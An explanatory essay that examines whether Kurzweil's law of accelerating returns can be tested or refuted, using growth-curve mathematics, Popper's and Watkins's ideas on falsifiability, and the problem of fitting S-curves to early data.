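# Can the Law of Accelerating Returns Be Refuted? Testing Claims of Exponentially Accelerating Technological Change

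## What the law of accelerating returns claims

The law of accelerating returns, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for since 1999, claims that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process, including technology, increases exponentially. From it, Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history, will come around 2045. Supporters point out that computation has been getting cheaper for more than a century. Critics object that "progress" has no agreed measure and that a law stated so loosely could be consistent with any evidence. The two sides often argue about different claims because the law's name covers several. Some concern the price of computing, for which good records exist, and others concern the pace of history as a whole.

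### Forerunners

The idea predates the computer, appearing in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) by the historian Henry Adams. Adams measured progress by the world's coal output and estimated that the power society drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he started from the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it for each earlier decade and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He then extended the acceleration back to 1400 and earlier using increasingly rough figures, remarking that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He expected every American of the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

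By 1909 Adams had replaced the doublings with shrinking phases, in an essay included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He dated a mechanical phase of thought from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. The next phase would last the square root of that, about seventeen and a half years, and the one after it about four. Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Extending the mechanical phase by a hundred years moved the end to about 2025. Adams advised the physicist to assign new values to the variables and try another arrangement if one didn't fit the facts.

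The word "singularity" comes from a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) described a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's paraphrase, and they don't specify a rate or a curve. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil takes them to mean that human progress repeatedly multiplies by a constant, which goes well beyond what Ulam reported.

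Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term "singularity" a narrower sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. He used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when the singularity would occur, but his argument does not depend on a law covering all technology.

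Kurzweil stated the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He wrote early on in Scientific American that as order increases exponentially, the time between salient events grows shorter. Kirkus Reviews identified this link as Kurzweil's way around the physical limits of the microchip. The critic Edward Rothstein found this part of the book more startling than its forecasts about machines, because it makes the speed of change independent of any particular invention. However, Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, added the condition that it must be possible to formalise the relation between order and chaos.

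### The argument of 2001

The standard statement of the law is Kurzweil's (2001) essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Kurzweil begins from positive feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods of one stage to create the next. He infers that the rate of progress increases exponentially, as do the "returns", meaning the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of what the process produces. In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil considers biological evolution one such process and technology its continuation.

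These steps require each year's gain in a technology's capability, x, to be proportional to the capability already there, so that dx/dt = kx. The solution is exponential growth. If spending on the technology also grows exponentially, so that dx/dt = k·e^(bt)·x, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's second loop. But if improvements became harder to find, so that the yearly gain in the first case rose only with the square root of x, capability would grow roughly as the square of time, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. The feedback would still be positive. Positive feedback therefore doesn't guarantee exponential growth, and only measurement can settle which curve a technology follows.

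The last statement concerns limits. Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one technical approach to a task, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. A paradigm delivers exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a new one replaces it and the growth continues. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) explains how this happens. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. As it matures, research money moves to possible successors, which by then usually have a niche of their own. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no smaller and still keep a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The overall exponential is made up of a series of these S-curves, so a technology that levels off does not contradict the law as long as a successor appears.

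Kurzweil does not expect the process to run out of resources. It draws on its own growing order and on the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies variety, and he regards both as relatively unbounded. He expects physical limits on computation to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil stated the law more modestly. He claimed that information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version describes falling prices and leaves out biological evolution and order, but Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045.

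### Four kinds of growth

People use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows fast. More precisely, types of growth differ in how the growth rate changes over time. The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity x increases per unit of time.

- *Exponential growth* has a constant growth rate r, and x = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is fixed too: a quantity that grows by 7.2 percent a year doubles about every ten years.
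- *Double exponential growth* has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, as r·e^(bt), so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Here x = x₀·exp[(r/b)(e^(bt) − 1)].
- *Hyperbolic growth* has a growth rate that rises in proportion to x, and it would reach infinity at a finite date T: x = x₀·T/(T − t).
- *Logistic growth*, the S-curve, has a growth rate that falls towards zero as x nears a ceiling K: x = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)).

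The table shows four quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every decade, the hyperbola goes to infinity at year 20, and the logistic curve levels off at 10.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |
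| Logistic | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Analysts usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A straight line on such a plot therefore means that the percentage growth rate is constant, however steep the line. Double exponential growth curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth also curves upward and becomes vertical at a finite date. Logistic growth starts out nearly straight and then flattens.

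### Four claims under one name

With these curves in hand, the law comes apart into four claims:

- (a) Some measures of technology grow exponentially.
- (b) The growth rates of those measures are themselves rising.
- (c) The overall rate of technical change doubles about every decade.
- (d) This leads to the Singularity, around the middle of the century.

Exponential growth in a measure (a) is not evidence that its growth rate is rising (b). If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years for a century, it would grow exponentially, but its growth rate would stay constant. Kurzweil has reported both patterns for computing. In 2001 he plotted 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale and found that the line curved upward, with a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time of writing. His 2024 graph, which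 runs from 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line". The later graph supports exponential growth at a steady rate and not the double exponential of 2001, though its later starting date may explain part of the difference.

Inferring the overall rate of change (c) from individual measures requires a further step. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of his San Francisco lecture, lists the graphs Kurzweil showed, including transistor prices, memory, bandwidth, Internet hosts, genome sequencing and nanotechnology patents. All of them rose exponentially, and he offered them as evidence that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. But each graph is evidence only about what it plots. Reaching an overall rate would mean deciding how to add memory chips to patents and how much weight to give everything that nobody plotted. A reader commenting at Econlib (2005),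 an economics site, asked whether one could draw the same curve for oil, basic medical care or housing, which probably cost more in constant dollars than in 1970.

Kurzweil's more direct argument for the overall rate is that paradigm shifts are getting faster. He believes the time they take halves every decade. He writes that a shift took a century or two a thousand years ago, while the World Wide Web took only a few years. He uses his chart of historical milestones to make the same argument. The argument depends entirely on which events count as paradigm shifts.

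The Singularity (d) does not follow mathematically from any of this. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a date, and Kurzweil has always accepted that growth rates will remain finite; in 2024 he calls the word "Singularity" a metaphor. An exponential curve also has no "knee", his term for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, soon before it turns explosive. Shifting the curve by ten years only multiplies it by a constant, so rescaling the axis moves the apparent knee. A date for the Singularity therefore has to come from some threshold outside the curve. The 2001 essay includes such thresholds, among them the year in which 1,000 dollars will buy the computing capacity of one human brain (about 2023) or of all human brains together (about 2049). Growth curves cannot show whether crossing them would transform the world, because that is a question about intelligence.

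### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure belongs to the claim about the overall rate. The twenty-first century, he forecasts, will bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress. The unit is a year of progress at the rate of 2000, and the rate doubles each decade. If every decade counts in full at the rate it reaches by its close, the first contributes 10 × 2 years, the second 10 × 4 and the tenth 10 × 1,024:

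10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same method reproduces his statement that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. But the method applies each decade's closing rate to the whole decade, while a smoothly doubling rate reaches that value only at the end. Adding up 2^(t/10) continuously over the century gives (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress, with 67 rather than 100 in the first 25 years. This correction does not seriously weaken his claim. It reduces the total by a little over a quarter, and on any consistent method the twenty-first century still brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth.

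The figures do not all come from one consistent method, though. Kurzweil valued the twentieth century at about 25 years of progress in 2001 and at about 20 in 2004. In 2005 he expected another twenty years' worth by 2014 and the same again in the following seven years, which makes forty by 2021. The same chapter repeats his claim of a century of progress in 25 years. Counted from 2000, that leaves sixty years of progress for 2021 to 2025. The Long Now summary uses a different unit and equates the changes of the next hundred years with those of the last 20,000. If the rate has doubled every decade throughout, the last 20,000 years amount to less than fifteen years at today's rate, about a thousandth of what 20,000 years at today's rate would bring. The summary may simply have garbled the talk.

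*How Much Progress?*, an undated post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises a blunter objection. Twenty thousand years of progress in a century implies growth of about 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. With steady doubling, each period brings as much progress as all the time before it, so humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years up to 1992. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he claims only that the rate is *currently* doubling every decade and that doublings took far longer in the distant past. But this does not help him much, because his estimate that the twentieth century achieved 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000 already assumes ten-year doublings back to 1900. Even if each earlier doubling took a hundred years, all progress before 1900 would equal about seven weeks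 at that rate.

That claim is obviously true for computing power, since nearly all of it is recent. It is very hard to believe for knowledge or human well-being, which is what the Princeton post means by progress. But Kurzweil never defines a year of progress. He does define order as information that fits a purpose, and he measures it by how well the information fits. The purpose is survival in biological evolution and making money in a stock-picking program, but he names none for technology as a whole.

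The economist Arnold Kling tried to give the unit a meaning in an essay that readers discussed at Econlib. He reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. That would raise output per hour about sevenfold in twenty years. But "the rate of progress is doubling" can describe two different curves. In the 20,000-year calculation, the *amount* of progress per year doubles each decade, which is ordinary exponential growth at a constant 7 percent a year. Kling instead doubled the *percentage* rate, which makes the growth double exponential. Barkley Rosser, another economist, replied that if research has diminishing returns, innovation could double without doubling productivity growth.

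Kurzweil's law has no unit of progress comparable to Adams's tons of coal, so nobody can determine whether the years from 2000 to 2014 brought twenty years' worth of progress, as he forecast, or fourteen, which would mean no acceleration.

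## The argument that the law cannot be refuted

Without a unit of progress, nobody can show that the law of accelerating returns is wrong. Critics have therefore argued more broadly that Kurzweil's law fits anything that might happen. The computer scientist Erik J. Larson made this argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) reviewed as a challenge to AI's boosters. In a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads, Larson wrote that the story of indefinitely accelerating progress "is not testable; we just have to wait around and see". If true AI doesn't arrive in the predicted year, someone can forecast another year a few decades later. Larson concluded that AI in this sense is unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific.

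Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A scientific law must forbid something, so that at least one possible observation would show it to be false.
2. The quantity that supposedly accelerates, whether progress, order or the rate of paradigm shifts, has no fixed measure.
3. When a technology stalls, a defender can call it an exhausted paradigm whose successor is on the way.
4. When a predicted date passes, a defender can set a later one.

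If all four premises hold, no observation could contradict the law, so it is not a scientific law. But the premises apply to different claims. The missing measure affects the claim that the overall rate of change doubles every decade. Defenders can protect claims about particular technologies, such as computing, from refutation by saying that a paradigm is exhausted, and they can protect the Singularity by moving its date. A premise can therefore be true of one claim and false of another.

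### What a law must forbid

The requirement that a law forbid something comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable because it rules out a white raven. Watkins showed in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) that favourable cases count for much less than people assume. The statement about ravens is logically equivalent to "everything is either black or not a raven", which fits a black shoe, a white swan and everything else in the universe except a raven of another colour. Someone who wonders whether all swans are white would learn much more by asking the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen one that wasn't than by asking how many white swans he has seen.

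Kurzweil's graphs of memory, bandwidth and genome sequencing show that some technologies have grown exponentially. Twenty more such graphs would add little support for a law covering all technology, unless Kurzweil had also looked for technologies that failed to grow this way.

Larson's last step, from "unfalsifiable" to "unscientific", is weaker. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that falsifiability admits bad theories and excludes good ones. The flat-earth theory of the nineteenth century was bad science even though it was falsifiable. On a flat disc centred on the North Pole, the southern tips of Africa and South America would lie much further apart than they do on a globe, and sailors could check the distance. Atomic theory turned out to be right, but it was unfalsifiable for most of its history because its supporters held that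 atoms were far too small to detect. Norton thinks the strength of the evidence is what matters. He treats unfalsifiability as a warning sign that a claim may have no contact with experience, or that its supporters may be dodging a refutation.

A milder premise is that a law compatible with every possible observation may still be true and may inspire useful work, but no observation can support it. This is enough for the critics, because Kurzweil presents his law as a finding that information technologies allow him to measure with "remarkable precision", and a finding needs evidence that could have turned out differently.

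### Progress without a fixed measure

Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, which raises the question of who sets the purpose. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that improving the solution to a problem increases order, whether the solution becomes simpler or more complex, and that this "just leaves the issue of defining the problem". Whether order has increased can depend entirely on that definition, so someone who may choose the problem afterwards can find progress in almost any record. For example, transatlantic air travel went backwards when Concorde retired in 2003 if the problem is to carry passengers quickly, but it has kept improving if the problem is to carry them safely.

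Paradigm shifts raise a similar difficulty, because their speed depends on the starting date one chooses. Kurzweil's example of a recent shift is the World Wide Web, which by his count took only a few years. If one counts from the first computer networks of the late 1960s, it took nearly thirty.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to this kind of looseness in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), where he accused Kurzweil and his followers of "para-science", which differs from real science in its methods and rigour. He complained that they neglect natural laws, define terms imprecisely, and fail to check data or estimate uncertainties. For instance, Kurzweil prints a correlation coefficient on his fitted curves as a mark of quality, although a line can correlate perfectly with data whose trend it badly misses. Modis's charge differs from Larson's because he finds parts of Kurzweil's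 argument definite enough to be wrong. He put the ultimate ceiling on computer power below 10²⁵ operations per second, where Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

For computing, in fact, the premise about measures is false. Kurzweil chose calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, and in 2001 he published a formula for it:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

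The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, with the doubling time shrinking from 1.2 years to 0.9 over that period. It rules out many possible outcomes. For example, a steady doubling time of a year and a half from 2000 would have made the 2023 figure about a hundred times lower.

Even so, the measure depends on which kind of calculation is counted. Kurzweil notes that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the calculations of a neural network, a computing system modelled loosely on brain cells, and he estimates that these are at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculations. Switching from one kind to the other would hide almost exactly the shortfall in the example. Kurzweil stated the assumption in advance, so he did not invent it to excuse a failure, but a fair test has to count the same kind of calculation throughout.

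### Exhausted paradigms and missing successors

Kurzweil's law lets a paradigm level off if another replaces it, so whether the law can be refuted depends largely on how firmly he predicts the replacement. At the *Information Technology Symposium* of 2000, he said that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to succeed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He could not say which would prevail, but he said that one of them "invariably" fits the need.

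Watkins analysed the logic of such statements, starting with the example of a mermaid. If someone claims that there is a mermaid in a particular stretch of water, a complete search will show whether the claim is true. If searchers can cover only a tenth of the area, their chance of finding her drops to one in ten, and if she could be anywhere in an infinite universe, it drops to zero. The bare claim that mermaids exist therefore gives no reason to expect any particular observation, so no failed search can refute it, although finding a mermaid would prove it.

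Statements such as "every substance has a solvent" can be neither proved nor refuted. Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements because they assert that for *all* things of one kind there is *some* thing of another. In symbols, the form is ∀x ∃y R(x, y), which means that for every x there is a y that stands in the relation R to it. If a chemist fails to dissolve gold, that does not refute the statement, because someone may still find a solvent. Dissolving gold confirms the statement in one case, but no number of such successes can prove it, since there are always more substances to try.

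A statement of this form becomes testable when it includes directions for finding the second thing. "Everybody has a mother" is testable if it specifies that an umbilical cord once joined mother and child, because a person who had started life in a test tube would then refute it. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" gives no such directions. A deadline can also make a statement testable. In Watkins's example of someone searching for a cure for a disease, the hypothesis that three years' hard research will uncover a cure is refuted if that research finds none, but no number of failures can refute the belief that a cure exists.

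The claim that every exhausted paradigm has a successor cannot be refuted, because it sets no deadline. If chips stopped improving and nothing replaced them for fifty years, a successor could still arrive later. Adding a deadline of ten years would make the claim refutable, but only if "exhausted" and "successor" were also defined. For example, a paradigm could count as exhausted once its doubling time had been twice the earlier average for five years, and a successor could be required to restore the old doubling time on the same measure. Without such definitions, a defender could deny that the old paradigm was exhausted or call any promising technology its successor.

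Anyone who predicts a particular exponential curve, as Kurzweil did with his formula, also cannot wait indefinitely for the next paradigm, because the longer progress stalls, the further it falls below the curve. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every year and then stays flat for ten years. It is then about a thousandth (1/2¹⁰) of what the old trend predicted. A new paradigm that restores yearly doubling would keep it at that fraction, and only one that improves faster than the old paradigm could close the gap.

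In 2001 Kurzweil made a more specific claim than he had at the symposium. He wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. This claim would be refuted if transistors kept shrinking after 2019, or if another technology, or none, took over. The symposium version cannot be refuted because it gave no date and did not name its twenty candidate technologies.

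Watkins considered such statements meaningful. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the scientific hypothesis that gold is insoluble, so it must be either true or false, even if no list of experiments could settle which. Physics can contradict the successor claim in the same way. Kurzweil counts speed among the returns that grow exponentially. But nothing travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least about 19 milliseconds to cover the roughly 5,570 kilometres from London to New York. The successor claim is therefore false if it covers every measure of every technology, because no series of successors can keep halving that delay for ever.

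The claim may still be useful to believe. Watkins thought that a researcher who stubbornly refuses to give up on a cure sometimes does more for science than one who soberly accepts failure. Engineers who assume that a successor technology exists will look for one. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil suspects that there is a deeper cause. But if Isaac is right, the trend is regular partly because people work to maintain it, and there is no reason to expect the same regularity from a technology whose makers have no such target.

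Sceptics rely on an all-and-some statement too. Modis holds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that every apparent one is the early part of an S-curve, so every growth process has some ceiling. However long a trend continues, a follower of Modis can reply that the ceiling lies further up. His forecast is refutable because it includes a figure of 10²⁵ operations per second, though he derived that figure from the position of the curve's "knee", which by his own account depends on the observer. No finite wait can establish a sceptic's claim that some paradigm will *never* find a successor, either.

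### Dates that move

The complaint about movable dates does not fit Kurzweil very well. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which AI will match every human ability. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In 2005 he dated the Singularity to 2045, and he kept that date in 2024. Henry Adams, by contrast, moved his date for the end of thought from 1921 to about 2025 within a single essay.

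The 2029 forecast is easier to check than the 2045 one. If the 2029 forecast is read literally, a single human task that no AI could do would refute it. The 2045 forecast also has a date, but nobody has said how to measure a billionfold increase in intelligence.

A date can also look more accurate than the forecast behind it. In one passage of his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected personal computers to match the human brain by around 2020. In another, he expected $1,000 worth of computing to do so around 2023. With yearly doubling, those three years make an eightfold difference in computing power. Kurzweil points out that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's capacity would shift his dates by only a few years. By the same arithmetic, a prediction that comes true ten years late may have been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

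Larson's point holds only in a narrower form. When a date passes without the predicted event, the dated prediction is false, whatever anyone forecasts next. But a missed date cannot disprove the undated belief that the Singularity will come some day, which is like the belief in a cure. Repeated misses should still lower confidence in that belief.

Some philosophers go further and call belief in the Singularity fideism, or belief that rests on faith. They compare it to belief in miracles, since both concern a momentous event, distant in time, that the believer has not seen. They argue that neither deductive proof nor empirical evidence adequately supports the belief. They would say the same even if the Singularity came, because they are criticizing the grounds for the belief, not its truth. Their standard of proof seems too high, since no forecast about technology can be deduced from certainties.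 Planners usually work with several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true, but this answers the charge of fideism only if they specify the signs in advance.

### Laws and trends

Popper had another objection, which applies even to claims with numbers and dates. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws of development. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the central passages, in which his argument depends on the difference between a law and a trend.

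Popper gave the example of a law that threads of a certain kind break under any weight above one pound. If someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, it will break. The law holds everywhere, and the two-pound weight is what Popper called an initial condition. A trend is the direction in which things have been moving, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx, for instance, described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, but that trend would be unlikely to continue if the population shrank rapidly. People who forget the conditions come to believe in "absolute trends", which would carry history in one direction whatever happens. Popper's remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear.

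Kurzweil's writings contain both absolute and conditional trends. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the law as his proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable", which makes it an absolute trend. But the trend in his mathematical model of computing is conditional, because the growth rate rises only as long as spending does. If spending levelled off, the model would yield exponential growth at a constant rate. If spending fell by half, the doubling time would double. Spending on computing can't grow faster than the economy for ever, so in the long run the growth rate could rise only as fast as the economy. These are the kind of conditional predictions Popper approved of, and anyone with figures for spending and performance can check them.

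Popper also doubted that anyone could establish a law from a single history. He wrote that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not tell us that it is going to turn into a butterfly. This is a serious problem for the claim about the overall rate of change, because the history of technology has happened only once. It is a much smaller problem for claims about particular technologies, because there are many of them and a forecaster can derive a rule from some and test it on the rest.

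In the book's preface, Popper argued that scientists cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, since anyone who could foresee a future discovery would already have made it. He limited this conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that he left room for predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Technology depends on new knowledge, so the argument seems to apply directly to Kurzweil.

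Kurzweil in effect answers that he predicts the overall trend, not individual discoveries. He admits that he cannot foresee which paradigm will win. In 2001 he wrote that every point on his curves represents an intense human drama of innovation and competition, and he found it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce smooth trends. An insurer likewise predicts how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. This is a good, if incomplete, answer, because Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of discoveries but not their rate. Insurers have long records showing that death rates change slowly, and only the records can show whether rates of technical progress are equally dependable.

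Other writers have thought Popper too strict. A reviewer of the book, in *Historical Laws* (1959), often could not tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* recommends looking for several middle-range laws instead of one universal law, and finding the limits within which each operates. "Computing power per dollar doubles every two years as long as spending on chip research keeps growing" would be a law of this kind. It is narrower than a law of all evolution, but it states the conditions under which it should hold.

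### Legitimate revisions and immunising moves

All scientists protect their theories to some extent. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions. When an observation conflicts with the core, they keep the core and adjust something else. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. As Norton recounts, astronomers never found Vulcan, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's motion.

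Protecting Newton's laws was reasonable in both cases, and only the outcome differed. Lakatos therefore called a programme progressive if its revisions led to new predictions that came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

By this test, Kurzweil's switch from counting transistors to counting calculations per dollar was a promising revision. Moore's law covers only chips, but the broader measure implies that growth should continue after transistors stop shrinking, which is a new and risky prediction. His 2024 statement does less well, because it narrows the law to information technologies and adds no new prediction. Such a retreat can be reasonable if its author concedes that the broader law lacked support.

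An immunising move is a change in a claim's terms, measure or deadline that protects the claim from contrary evidence without adding new predictions. Popper called such devices "conventionalist stratagems". Several are open to a defender of accelerating returns:

- *Changing the measure.* If one kind of calculation stops getting cheaper, the defender switches to another that hasn't stopped.
- *Narrowing the subject.* Kurzweil applies his law to "any true evolutionary process". The word "true" would let him exclude any process that failed to accelerate.
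- *Waiting for a successor.* The defender calls a stalled technology an exhausted paradigm and sets no deadline for its replacement.
- *Moving the date.* The defender replaces a failed forecast with a later one and does not count the failure.
- *Treating a flat record as an early stage.* Kurzweil writes that an exponential trend in its early stages is so flat that it looks like no trend at all. This is true of an ordinary graph, but a record that is flat on a logarithmic scale shows no growth.
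- *Scoring generously.* The defender can pick historical events after the fact, credit vaguely worded predictions, as the journalist John Rennie accused Kurzweil of doing, or put slow economic growth down to benefits that the statistics miss.

Sceptics can also protect their claims from refutation. They can raise the predicted ceiling of an S-curve each time the trend passes it, or decide, once a machine has learned a task, that the task never required intelligence.

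### Observations that would refute each claim

Two of the claims cannot be refuted: the one about the overall rate of change, because that rate has no unit, and the prediction that successor technologies will appear, when it sets no deadline. Kurzweil's formula for computing can be refuted, while the Singularity falls in between because it has a predicted date but no agreed sign of its arrival. Even the modest claim that some measures of technology grow exponentially can't be tested until someone names a measure, because it doesn't say which ones do.

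The table restates each of the four claims in a form that evidence could refute. The thresholds are examples, and others might choose stricter or looser ones, but they have to choose them before seeing the results.

| Claim | What shields it as it stands | A testable version | What would refute that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Some measures of technology grow exponentially | The choice of measure is open | Calculations per second per 1,000 constant dollars, for one fixed kind of calculation, double every one to three years in each decade | A decade with an average doubling time outside that range |
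| (b) Their growth rates are rising | The starting date is open | The doubling time of the same measure is shorter in each twenty-year period than in the one before | A twenty-year period in which the doubling time stays the same or lengthens |
| (c) The overall rate of change doubles about every decade | Progress has no unit | Judges who do not know the purpose of the test list major innovations by fixed criteria, and the number doubles each decade | A number that grows by less than half per decade for three decades |
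| (d) The Singularity comes around the middle of the century | The event has no definition | World economic output doubles within a single year by the end of 2045 | The end of 2045 without such a year |

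## Whether early data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

A forecaster cannot tell from a record of steady doubling how long the doubling will last. Kurzweil would extend the trend, while Modis, who regards every exponential as the early part of an S-curve, would look for its ceiling. A forecaster can decide between them only with data from late in the trend, after the two curves have visibly separated.

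### Why an S-curve starts out exponential

A quantity x that follows a logistic curve grows at the rate

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. The bracket works as a brake. When x is 1 percent of K, it lowers the growth rate by only 1 percent, so x grows almost exactly like the exponential dx/dt = r·x. When x reaches half of K, the growth rate has halved.

In the distant past the two curves coincide. If p is the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, the exponential later stands above it by the fraction p/(1 − p). Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tabulated this gap. He describes it as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his figures are fractions of the S-curve's current level:

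| Share of the ceiling reached | 10% | 13% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential exceeds the S-curve by | 11% | 15% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Modis thinks most people would notice a 15 percent gap between an exponential and an S-curve. If so, S-curve growth that still looks exponential has reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling and must increase at least sevenfold to reach it.

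In practice, a gap of 15 percent is easy to miss. On a logarithmic plot that covers a millionfold increase, it takes up about 1 percent of the height. A forecaster also has to fit the exponential to the data, and the fitted line tilts toward the data, which makes the gap smaller. Modis's example is cumulative US oil production. An exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, and by 1951 the total had reached around 20 percent of the ceiling.

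In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis also sets an upper limit on the remaining growth. He argues that a process below 10 percent of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society, much as a tree seedling below a tenth of its full height is at the mercy of rabbits. He concludes that any trend that looks exponential and ready to take off can grow only by another factor of seven to ten. The seven follows from the formula, given his judgement about the 15 percent. But the early shape of a curve doesn't rule out a ceiling a thousand times higher, so the ten depends on his claim about social impact, which his own cases don't support. By his reckoning, American oil had reached only 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had already replaced almost all horses.

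### How far off a fitted ceiling can be

Measurement error makes the ceiling much harder to find. Suppose that a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,100, and that exact readings ten years apart give 22, 50 and 110. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three readings are enough to calculate the ceiling. Writing y for 1/x,

1/K = (y₀y₂ − y₁²) / (y₀ + y₂ − 2y₁),

which gives 1,100, as it should. Now let the last reading be wrong by up to 5 percent:

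| Last reading | Error | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 104.5 | 5% too low | 430 |
| 110 | none | 1,100 |
| 113.6 | 3.3% too high | none: the points lie on an exponential |
| 115.5 | 5% too high | none: the curve reaches infinity 37 years later |

If the middle reading is also 5 percent too high while the last is 5 percent too low, the estimated ceiling drops to about 235. Errors of 5 percent can therefore make the same process look like an S-curve that is nearly half complete, an exponential, or runaway growth.

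More readings help, because their errors partly cancel, but less than one might hope. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated five readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27 percent of the ceiling, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, which excludes the most extreme estimates. Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88. It averaged 1.04 when they also supplied the true growth rate. They warn that the uncertainty in any single run is far larger than these averages suggest.

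Sandberg and colleagues also show that even perfect data may not be enough to tell an exponential from an S-curve. Real growth need not slow as gradually as a logistic curve does. They describe a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling and slow only after that. Before any of them reaches that point, curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical, so no number of exact readings can distinguish them. Something similar may happen when a new product spreads, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their purchases may be a poor guide to how many cautious people will follow.

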